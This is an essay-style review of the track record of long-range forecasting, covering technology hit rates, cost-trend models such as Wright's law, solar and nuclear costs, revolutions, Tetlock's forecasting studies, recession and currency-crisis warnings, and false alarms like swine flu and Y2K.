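In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers, but they also expected people to be able to hibernate for months or years, which is still not possible.

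In a 2002 paper, Richard Albright checked the list by having eight people with scientific backgrounds rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best mark. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts passed.

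It's hard to tell if 45% is a good result, because Kahn and Wiener didn't give a probability for each item, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that this means chances of roughly 17% to 83%, so they must have thought everything on the first list was more than 83% likely. If so, they were far too confident.

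Their accuracy also varied by field. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but fewer than about half of those in other fields were. Albright suggested that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so people could forecast them by extending the trend.

### Hit rates from 14% to 76%

Other researchers have checked long-range forecasts too, with very different results.

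| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright (2002) | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues (2013) | About 300, all on technology | Event within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins (2018) | 435, all at least ten years ahead | Same as Fye and colleagues | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
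| Kott and Perconti (2018) | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Working system exists somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |

Under the 30% rule, a prediction made in 1990 that an event will happen in 2000 counts as a hit if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made 30 years ahead gets a window of 18 years. These wider windows may be partly why Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found no drop in accuracy at longer ranges.

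The same firm carried out the Fye and Mullins studies using the same rule, but the hit rate for technology forecasts was 14% in one study, for forecasts more than ten years ahead, and 37% in the other, for forecasts of ten years or more. The hit rate evidently depends a great deal on which forecasts are checked.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used an easier test. They took forecasts from five sources, one of them a thriller by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess them. A forecast was fully correct if, by 2020, any country had a system that had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in experimental use, even if it wasn't widely used. The scientists made their assessments by 2018, so a few forecasts they marked wrong may have come true by 2020.

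Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. This resembles Albright's result for computers, although the forecasters and judges were different.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about sudden change, because military planners could be right in every forecast they made and still lose a war to a weapon they hadn't predicted.

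Mullins's test doesn't support her most encouraging claim, that every forecasting method beats guessing. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, then checked whether any method was clearly worse. Expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time in this test, but they passed because the sample was too small to rule out bad luck. Forecasts based on numerical trends did much better, at 49%. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and the trend forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. The difference between the methods' success rates may therefore be due more to the documents than to the methods themselves.

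Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and then advised people not to draw major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives his reasons for doubting such collections, including that many forecasts are too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another was that there would be "wide access" to a central data store by 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

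Most of the forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

The record can also be skewed by which forecasts are chosen. People who believe in long-range forecasting tend to quote famous successes, and sceptics famous failures. Forecasters can also improve their hit rate by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Most of these collections don't compare forecasts with a simple baseline, which would show how easy the questions were.

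A precise forecast can be scored as a failure even when it seems fairly close. In 1978, forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to have jobs in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. Mullins's method treated the forecast as a prediction of when employment would first reach about 55%. That happened in 1985, just outside the permitted window, so the forecast counted as a failure.

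I would put little weight on any of these hit rates.

The gap between information technology and other fields is more believable because two groups of judges found it in separate sets of forecasts. The annual picks of breakthrough technologies by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* did poorly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* links this to the magazine's likely focus on scientific advances, and suggests watching for technologies that are already improving quickly.

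### Forecasting costs from past costs

Cost records avoid many of these problems. Solar panels have a recorded price for each year, so researchers don't have to decide what "wide access" means and can test a forecasting method on hundreds of past dates.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested cost forecasts for 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and aluminium. They picked a year, fitted a formula to the data before it, forecast the later costs and compared them with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

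Of the six formulas tested, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, it falls by a constant percentage each year.

The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year, which is a constant yearly rate of decline, as Moore's law predicts. This makes it hard to tell from past costs alone which law is right. The difference matters to governments because subsidising production makes a technology cheaper sooner if Wright's law is correct, but doesn't change how fast its cost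 falls if Moore's law is.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both therefore has little more reason for confidence than if she had used only one.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

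y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks don't fade, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then continues at that rate from the latest cost. If her estimate is μ̂, her error after h years is

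h(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next h shocks

An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. She multiplies her mistake about the rate by h, so it adds h²K²/m to the variance of her error. The h new shocks add hK². The total is

K²(h + h²/m)

With ten past changes, this is 1.1K² for a forecast one year ahead and 20K² for one ten years ahead. The typical error is its square root, so it is about 4.3 times as large at ten years as at one. The table gives typical errors as multiples of K.

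| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 5.8 |

When a forecast reaches further ahead than its data go back, most of the expected error comes from misestimating the trend's rate of change. This applies to AI forecasters who extend a trend from the last two or three years into the 2030s.

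Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Allowing for this made the predicted errors match the real ones well. It also raises the predicted ten-year error from 4.3 to about 5.7 times the one-year error.

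For solar panels, the formula uses the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt and 33 past yearly price changes, which averaged a fall of about 10%. It gives a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. The range is wide, but the chance of a higher price in 2030 than in 2013 is roughly 5%, so an investor can still conclude that panels will very probably get cheaper.

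They also found that technologies with faster-falling costs have larger shocks. On their figures, a forecaster who uses ten years of data to predict that a cost will reach some level in ten years will typically be wrong by around five years. The error is roughly the same whether the cost falls by 10% or 40% a year.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell as they increased the number of past changes they used from four to 16, so the underlying rates were stable enough for older data to help. This counts against relying only on the most recent part of a trend. But Todd's AI forecasts were too slow because he gave weight to the older trend. In the cost data, using a longer record works better on average, but an individual technology can change pace permanently, as space launch seems to have done. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law closely, but have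 fallen faster with each doubling since about 2010.

#### The technologies left out

The 53 technologies aren't a fair sample of the technologies people have tried to improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs showed no statistically clear decline over the whole record. That makes sense for studying technologies that improve, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which ones will. Technologies that failed early may never have had cost records.

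Nearly three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of many of the chemicals' raw materials, so a few more years of data would have been a much harder test of the trends.

### Why experts underestimated solar power

Many energy experts underestimated solar power even after decades of falling prices. The best-known example is the forecasting record of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. Through the 2000s and 2010s, it repeatedly published main scenarios in which yearly solar installations stayed roughly level or grew slowly. Actual installations grew rapidly, so each new set of scenarios started from a higher figure.

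The agency in effect forecast almost no change in a quantity that was growing exponentially. It has said that its scenarios show where stated policies would lead and aren't predictions, which is a fair defence of a single edition. But anyone who used the main scenario for planning would have erred in the same direction for years.

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from trend models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the true costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often.

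Even the models underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six independent ones. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, co-author Laura Diaz Anadon similarly warns that the study covered one period and technologies whose costs move together.

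Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overestimated how quickly two clean energy technologies, green hydrogen and carbon capture, would progress.

Experts may have social reasons to be cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. He also warned that prices could stop falling. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the main raw material, became much more expensive.

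Experts' ranges are also often too narrow, so actual values fall outside them too often (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*).

Asking experts to describe a technology may work better than asking them to forecast its costs. In the 2024 study *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customers needed them adapted, rather than about future costs. They then matched the answers to the rates at which the costs of similar technologies had fallen. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The method doesn't need a long price record, so it could help with new technologies. But the test covered only three technologies, and the researchers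 already knew how their costs had turned out.

### Nuclear power and aircraft speed

Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both date from the late 1950s. By 2013, a watt of solar capacity cost about 1/2,300 of what it had in 1956, after inflation. Electricity from new American nuclear plants had become two or three times more expensive. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

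In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear power rose by an average of about 14% a year over 20 years, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted further increases. Nuclear power is often used as a warning against extending trends, but the forecasters who were wrong had expected it to get cheaper despite its record, perhaps because most new technologies do. Nuclear plants are large and engineers adapt them to each site, so they seem unlike the simple, standardised products whose costs fall fastest.

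Aircraft speed is a better example of a trend that stopped. A British Gloster Meteor set a world record of 606 miles an hour in 1945, and an American SR-71 reached 2,193 in 1976, which is still the record for jet aircraft. If the record had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would now be about 17,500 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Airliner speeds stopped rising even earlier. Apart from Concorde, which flew commercially from 1976 to 2003, airliners still cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Supersonic flight burns a lot of fuel and is very loud, and most passengers preferred cheaper tickets. Engineers kept improving aircraft, but mainly by making them cheaper to run, quieter and safer. A forecaster who extends a trend is therefore also predicting that people will keep paying for improvement in the quantity being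 measured.

### Sudden jumps above the trend

A technology can also jump far ahead of its trend. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published an investigation of 37 historical trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten events clearly exceeded a century of progress on some measure, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump.

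AI Impacts treats its figure as at most an upper bound on the chance that a typical technology will jump. The researchers were looking for discontinuities, so they chose many of the trends because they or others suspected one.

The result also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any ship before it, but it lost money, and nobody built a bigger one for about 40 years.

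Large jumps seem much rarer in data on ordinary product costs. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme forecast errors were more common than their formula predicts. One likely reason is that a single machine can set a record for size or speed, while a product's average cost changes only as many factories adopt a better method. AI benchmark scores are more like size and speed records, since one new model can suddenly raise the best score. The cost of doing a whole industry's work with AI should change more gradually.

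A jump above the trend need not surprise everyone. When the George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931, its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record, making it one of AI Impacts' ten discontinuities. Extrapolating from earlier bridges would not have predicted that length, but the public could see the bridge being built from 1927. The atomic bomb also took years to build, but only people with access to the secret project could have foreseen it.

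## Political and economic ruptures, missed and falsely predicted

A revolution can be as hard for outsiders to foresee as the atomic bomb was, and its own leaders may not foresee it either. In the spring of 1978, the Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah of Iran would put down the unrest. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. The Shah fled in January 1979, and Khomeini was in power by mid-February.

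*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives similar examples from the French and Russian revolutions. Early in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would not live to see the revolution. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders in the capital, "but nothing serious". These cases show that people with good information and a strong motive to be right can still fail to foresee a revolution, but they can't show how often revolutions come as a surprise, because Kuran chose ones that did.

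### Why revolutions surprise revolutionaries

In Kuran's theory, people who dislike a government hide their views while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. Let x be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of the population that she expects to support it openly. She supports it openly herself when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

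F is what she gains from other people if they know her as an opposition supporter, and f is what she gains if they know her as a government supporter. Each grows with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which increases as her public position gets closer to her private one. Her choice doesn't depend on whether the revolution would improve her life, since one more protester won't decide the outcome.

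A larger S raises the left-hand side and lowers the right, so each person has a threshold, a level of open opposition at which she will join in. (The sociologist Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to explain riots.)

Imagine a country of ten people. The table gives the number of others who must already be protesting before each person joins.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
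|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| June | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

In January, A protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. By June, B has become slightly braver and needs only one. B joins A, and those two are enough to bring out C. Three protesters bring out D and E, five bring out F, six bring out G and H, and eight bring out I. Nine of the ten are now protesting, although the average threshold has fallen only from 4.4 to 4.3.

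In a neighbouring country, A's threshold is also 0, but the other nine people all have a threshold of 2. The average threshold is 1.8, much lower than in the first country, but A will go on protesting alone because the others won't join until two people are protesting.

An ordinary survey would find no difference between January and June. People who are afraid to protest are probably also afraid to confide in a stranger, so the pollster would count one opponent and nine supporters both times. An anonymous survey would reveal the discontent, but it would make the neighbouring country appear to be in more danger. Asking people for their thresholds might not help either, because B may not know how she will react to a crowd until she sees one. Real pollsters also interview perhaps a thousand people out of millions, so they would probably never meet B.

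#### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran later used the same theory to explain the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. In January 1989, the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces didn't shoot. Several hundred thousand were marching there by the end of the month, and the Wall opened on 9 November. A few months later, the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

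In surveys reproduced by the German Historical Institute, the share of West Germans, who could answer pollsters freely, who expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future rose from 7% in 1983 to 23% in 1989. The institute attributes the increase to reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union. If the 1989 survey was taken before the Berlin Wall opened, as that explanation suggests, the public had noticed an early sign and adjusted its expectations in the right direction, though most people still didn't expect reunification.

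A few people did predict the end of the Soviet system. The dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote in 1969 that the Soviet Union would break up by the mid-1980s, after a war with China. He was right about the break-up but wrong about the war, and his date was several years too early. Singling him out afterwards is an example of the forecaster's dilemma, because nobody has counted the essays that predicted the end of regimes that survived.

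Kuran's theory perhaps explains surprises too easily, because anyone can suppose afterwards that the thresholds were low in Iran and high in some country that stayed quiet. Macy and Evtushenko list audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings among the events that researchers have explained with related models. Kuran also argues, following Tocqueville, that a harsh government is in most danger when it eases repression, as the French and Iranian monarchies both did before they fell. This claim is easier to test, but a test would also have to count the governments that eased repression and survived.

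Even if nobody can observe thresholds, forecasters might still be able to tell fragile countries from stable ones.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Philip Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 participants were academics, government analysts, journalists and others who commented or advised on politics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next few years. By 2003 he had about 82,000 forecasts to score.

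The experts were overconfident. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and roughly a quarter of those they had called nearly certain did not happen. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The original study did not find that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often claim it did.

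The experts' accuracy seemed to depend more on how they reasoned than on what they had studied. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big idea, were less accurate than the foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. The hedgehogs, whom journalists tended to prefer, were especially poor at long-range forecasts in their own fields.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which looked for people who could do better. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament set up by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro, and could revise them daily. The project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams. The superforecasters kept most of their lead in later years, so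 their success wasn't just luck. About an hour's training in base rates and probability also made ordinary volunteers more accurate. The project beat its university rivals so clearly that IARPA stopped funding them after two years.

But most of the questions resolved within a year, and few concerned a rupture. A forecaster could score very well largely by knowing how rarely governments fall or borders move within three months. That knowledge is real, but it would also have led her to dismiss the first weeks of the Iranian revolution.

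### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked small groups of experts to forecast much further ahead in 1988 and 1997. In both years he asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which would lose territory to secession or have their borders redrawn. The last of the 25-year forecasts reached its end date in 2022.

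Tetlock and colleagues asked only about plausible candidates for change, because cases such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon are easy to predict. About 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years. The Brier scores in the table are averages over all three periods. Skill, calculated from their figures, compares the forecasters' accuracy with that of always forecasting the overall frequency of change.

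| | Experts' score | Non-experts' score | Experts' skill | Non-experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 56% | 25% |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 28% |

Both groups showed some skill at forecasting both nuclear weapons and borders, more than a strict sceptic about long-range forecasting would expect. Expertise greatly improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but did not improve those about borders. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

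The sample is tiny, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. Four of the 13 respondents in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation experts. More importantly, only three countries became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so they counted twice. A correct hunch about Pakistan could account for much of the experts' lead. Participants had to round their answers to the nearest tenth, and 65% of the answers were zero.

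The same forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, most clearly over the first five years. Proliferation experts exaggerated the nuclear danger less than others did. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the opposite, because alarm makes specialists' field look important.

They also checked how much the result depended on how events happened to turn out. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

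*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss something important. Speed may also matter, since a bomb programme takes years and needs reactors or centrifuges, some of which satellites can photograph, while a secession can depend on how many people will join a crowd next month.

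### Recessions that economists missed and imagined

Recessions are far more common than revolutions, so the record of forecasting them is much longer. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared the average forecasts of private economists for 63 countries with what happened between 1992 and 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years.

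| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False forecasts of recession | Recession forecasts that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

Of the 153 recessions, private economists missed 148 in their forecasts from April of the year before. The International Monetary Fund missed 147 and predicted 14 that did not happen. Even in October of the recession year, private economists were still forecasting growth in 35 cases.

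The IMF's record looks even worse when smaller economies are included. The economist Andrew Brigden calculated that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of the recessions since 1988 by the spring of the year they occurred (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). The figure from An and colleagues for the same point in the year is just over half.

These counts partly reflect how economists report their forecasts. Suppose an economist sees a 70% chance that output will grow by 3% and a 30% chance that it will shrink by 2%. Her average forecast is 1.5% growth. If the recession came, An and colleagues would record a miss, even though she had given it a 30% chance, because a single growth figure can't show that risk.

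That doesn't excuse the early forecasts. If economists had seen the danger, they would at least have forecast lower growth before recessions than before ordinary years. An and colleagues found that the two sets of forecasts were almost the same at the start of the preceding year and began to separate only around the middle of it. Economists then cut their forecasts in small steps month after month, which suggests they were slow to absorb bad news they already had.

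Economists may also have kept quiet because a false alarm would hurt their reputations more than a miss that everyone shared. But this wouldn't explain why they also underestimated booms. In December of boom years, their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Similar errors in both directions suggest that forecasters and their models had trouble with any large departure from normal.

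Sceptics about alarms often assume that forecasters cry wolf all the time. Here they hardly ever did. Only eight of 1,153 years without a recession brought a false alarm the previous April, and when economists did forecast a recession that early, it was about three times as likely as usual. (The averages hide individual pessimists, some of whom predict a recession every year.)

### An alarm for currency crises

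In a currency crisis, investors sell off a country's currency, and either its value collapses or the government quickly uses up its reserves defending it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a warning system based on monthly figures such as exports and share prices. They chose a threshold for each indicator and treated any month in which the indicator crossed it as a signal that a crisis might come within 24 months.

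Every month then belongs in one of four boxes.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is

[B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a false signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one. A useless indicator, which signals equally often in both kinds of month, has a ratio of 1. Kaminsky and colleagues set each indicator's threshold where the ratio was lowest.

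The real exchange rate, which shows whether a currency has become overvalued after allowing for inflation, did best. It signalled in about 25% of months in the two years before a crisis and 5% of other months, so the ratio of its false-alarm rate to its correct-signal rate was about 0.2. Dividing the odds of a crisis by this ratio gives the odds after a signal. More than a quarter of the months in the data were pre-crisis months, so a signal raised the chance of a crisis within two years to about two-thirds. If only 2% of months had been pre-crisis months, the same signal would have meant a 9% chance.

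An alarm that hardly ever sounds can also have a low ratio. The economists' recession forecasts from the previous April had a ratio of about 0.21, nearly as good as the exchange rate's, but they predicted only 3% of recessions. A government that wants to avoid crises would probably accept a higher ratio to predict more of them.

A harder test is whether thresholds that suit past crises also work for new ones. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, applied an extended version of the method to the crises of 1997 and 1998 and found that it anticipated some of them fairly well. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, she later concluded that the method identifies vulnerable countries but raises many false alarms and can't predict when a crisis will come. Kaminsky (2000) compared 102 crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian crises of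 1997 were not of a new kind, because they too had struck economies already in distress. But economies can stay in distress for a long time without a crisis, which makes the timing hard to predict.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose one kind of rupture occurs in a country in 2% of years. An alarm sounds before 80% of these ruptures, but also in 10% of the years without one. The table shows the expected results for a total of 1,000 years of observation across many countries.

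| | Rupture | No rupture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms come before a rupture, so the chance of a rupture after an alarm is 14%. This alarm's noise-to-signal ratio is 0.125, which is better than the exchange rate's. Most of its warnings are still false because ruptures, like mutinies and falling governments, are far rarer than cases in which nothing happens.

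Catching every rupture would only slightly raise the chance that one follows an alarm, to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 45%. Anyone who wants people to believe warnings of rare events should therefore reduce false positives first.

The alarm is still useful. It raises the chance of a rupture sevenfold, and the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to less than 0.5%. A government that acted only when a rupture was more likely than not would ignore every alarm, including the 16 that were correct.

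A person who ignores it will usually look sensible, at least for a while. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up over time. If the yearly chance is f and the years are independent, the chance of at least one rupture in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If a rupture has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is about 40%. Someone who predicts each January that nothing will happen that year is very likely to be right in any given year, but has that same 40% chance of being disastrously wrong at least once in a 25-year career.

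### Slow recovery as a sign of collapse

Scientists who study lakes and climates have looked for a more general early sign. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. In the same way, a boat with too much cargo on deck takes longer to right itself after each wave, and even a small wave can capsize it.

A simple model shows what to look for. Let x be how far a system is from its normal state, and suppose that each day

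x_{t+1} = a · x_t + a new random shock

If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one day and an eighth after three days. If a is 0.95, 86% remains after three days. New shocks add to what is left of the old ones, so the system strays further from normal when a is higher. Its variance is 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of the shocks, or about 1.3 times when a is 0.5 and 10 times when a is 0.95. Each day's value also resembles the previous day's more closely, because the correlation between them (the autocorrelation) equals a. An observer who can't measure a directly can watch for rising variance and autocorrelation.

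Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tried this on a real lake in an experiment published in 2011. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish, which eventually transformed the food web, and watched an undisturbed lake nearby for comparison. The warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before the change was complete.

Most studies have no control system for comparison. They start with a famous collapse, look back at the data and find that variance or autocorrelation had been rising. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected that this makes the signs look more predictive than they are. They simulated systems that weren't approaching any tipping point and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. Those runs often showed the supposed warning signs too. A system collapses by chance only after an unusual series of shocks in the same direction, and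 in the data such a series looks like slow recovery.

They compared this to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. Researchers who study only collapses, or only fallen governments, never learn how often the same signs appear and nothing happens.

Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined American and European share indices before major crashes and found rising variance but no critical slowing down. Markets may therefore become more turbulent before a crash without approaching the kind of tipping point that critical slowing down precedes. The method is even harder to apply to revolutions, because it needs a long series of frequent measurements and nobody has daily data on hidden opposition.

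### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus normally found in pigs, and tests suggested it had infected about 200 others at the base. Many scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American.

The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but more than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December. The government then stopped the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

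The swine flu warning was a false alarm, but it's hard to say whether it was a bad forecast. Health officials told the White House that widespread swine flu was a strong possibility, without giving a probability. If they meant 10%, we should expect no widespread swine flu nine times out of ten. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, so a 10% chance of anything similar would have justified an expensive response.

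The response was easier to fault. Some advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Others replied that flu might spread faster than doctors could vaccinate people. That was a reasonable worry in March, but less so by September, because the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. The plan never required officials to reassess the danger, so they began vaccinating people against a virus that nobody had seen for months.

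### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned through the 1990s that banking, electricity and other systems could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that fixing the problem would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong that night, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

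A warning can turn out wrong because people acted on it, as probably happened with some COVID-19 projections. The year 2000 fault in computer programs was certainly real, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. Some of the faults they missed did harm. American spy satellites lost part of their ground processing for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

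It is less clear how much damage the repairs prevented. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because those countries relied less on old mainframe programs and used software that American companies had already repaired. They could also fix faults as they appeared, which would have been riskier if everyone had done it.

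Forecasters could make such warnings easier to judge by giving two probabilities beforehand, one assuming that people do nothing and one allowing for the action the forecasters expect. If people act, only the second can be scored directly. The American economist Edward Yardeni gave the second kind when he put the chance of a global recession in 2000 at 70%. The world economy grew by more than 4% that year. Yardeni knew about the Y2K repairs and thought they would fall short, so their success doesn't excuse his forecast.

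## AI forecasts made before 2024

AI researchers have raised false alarms too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person could do. A base rate for claims about AI would have to include forgotten predictions as well as well-known ones like Simon's, but sceptics treat the well-known ones as the base rate.

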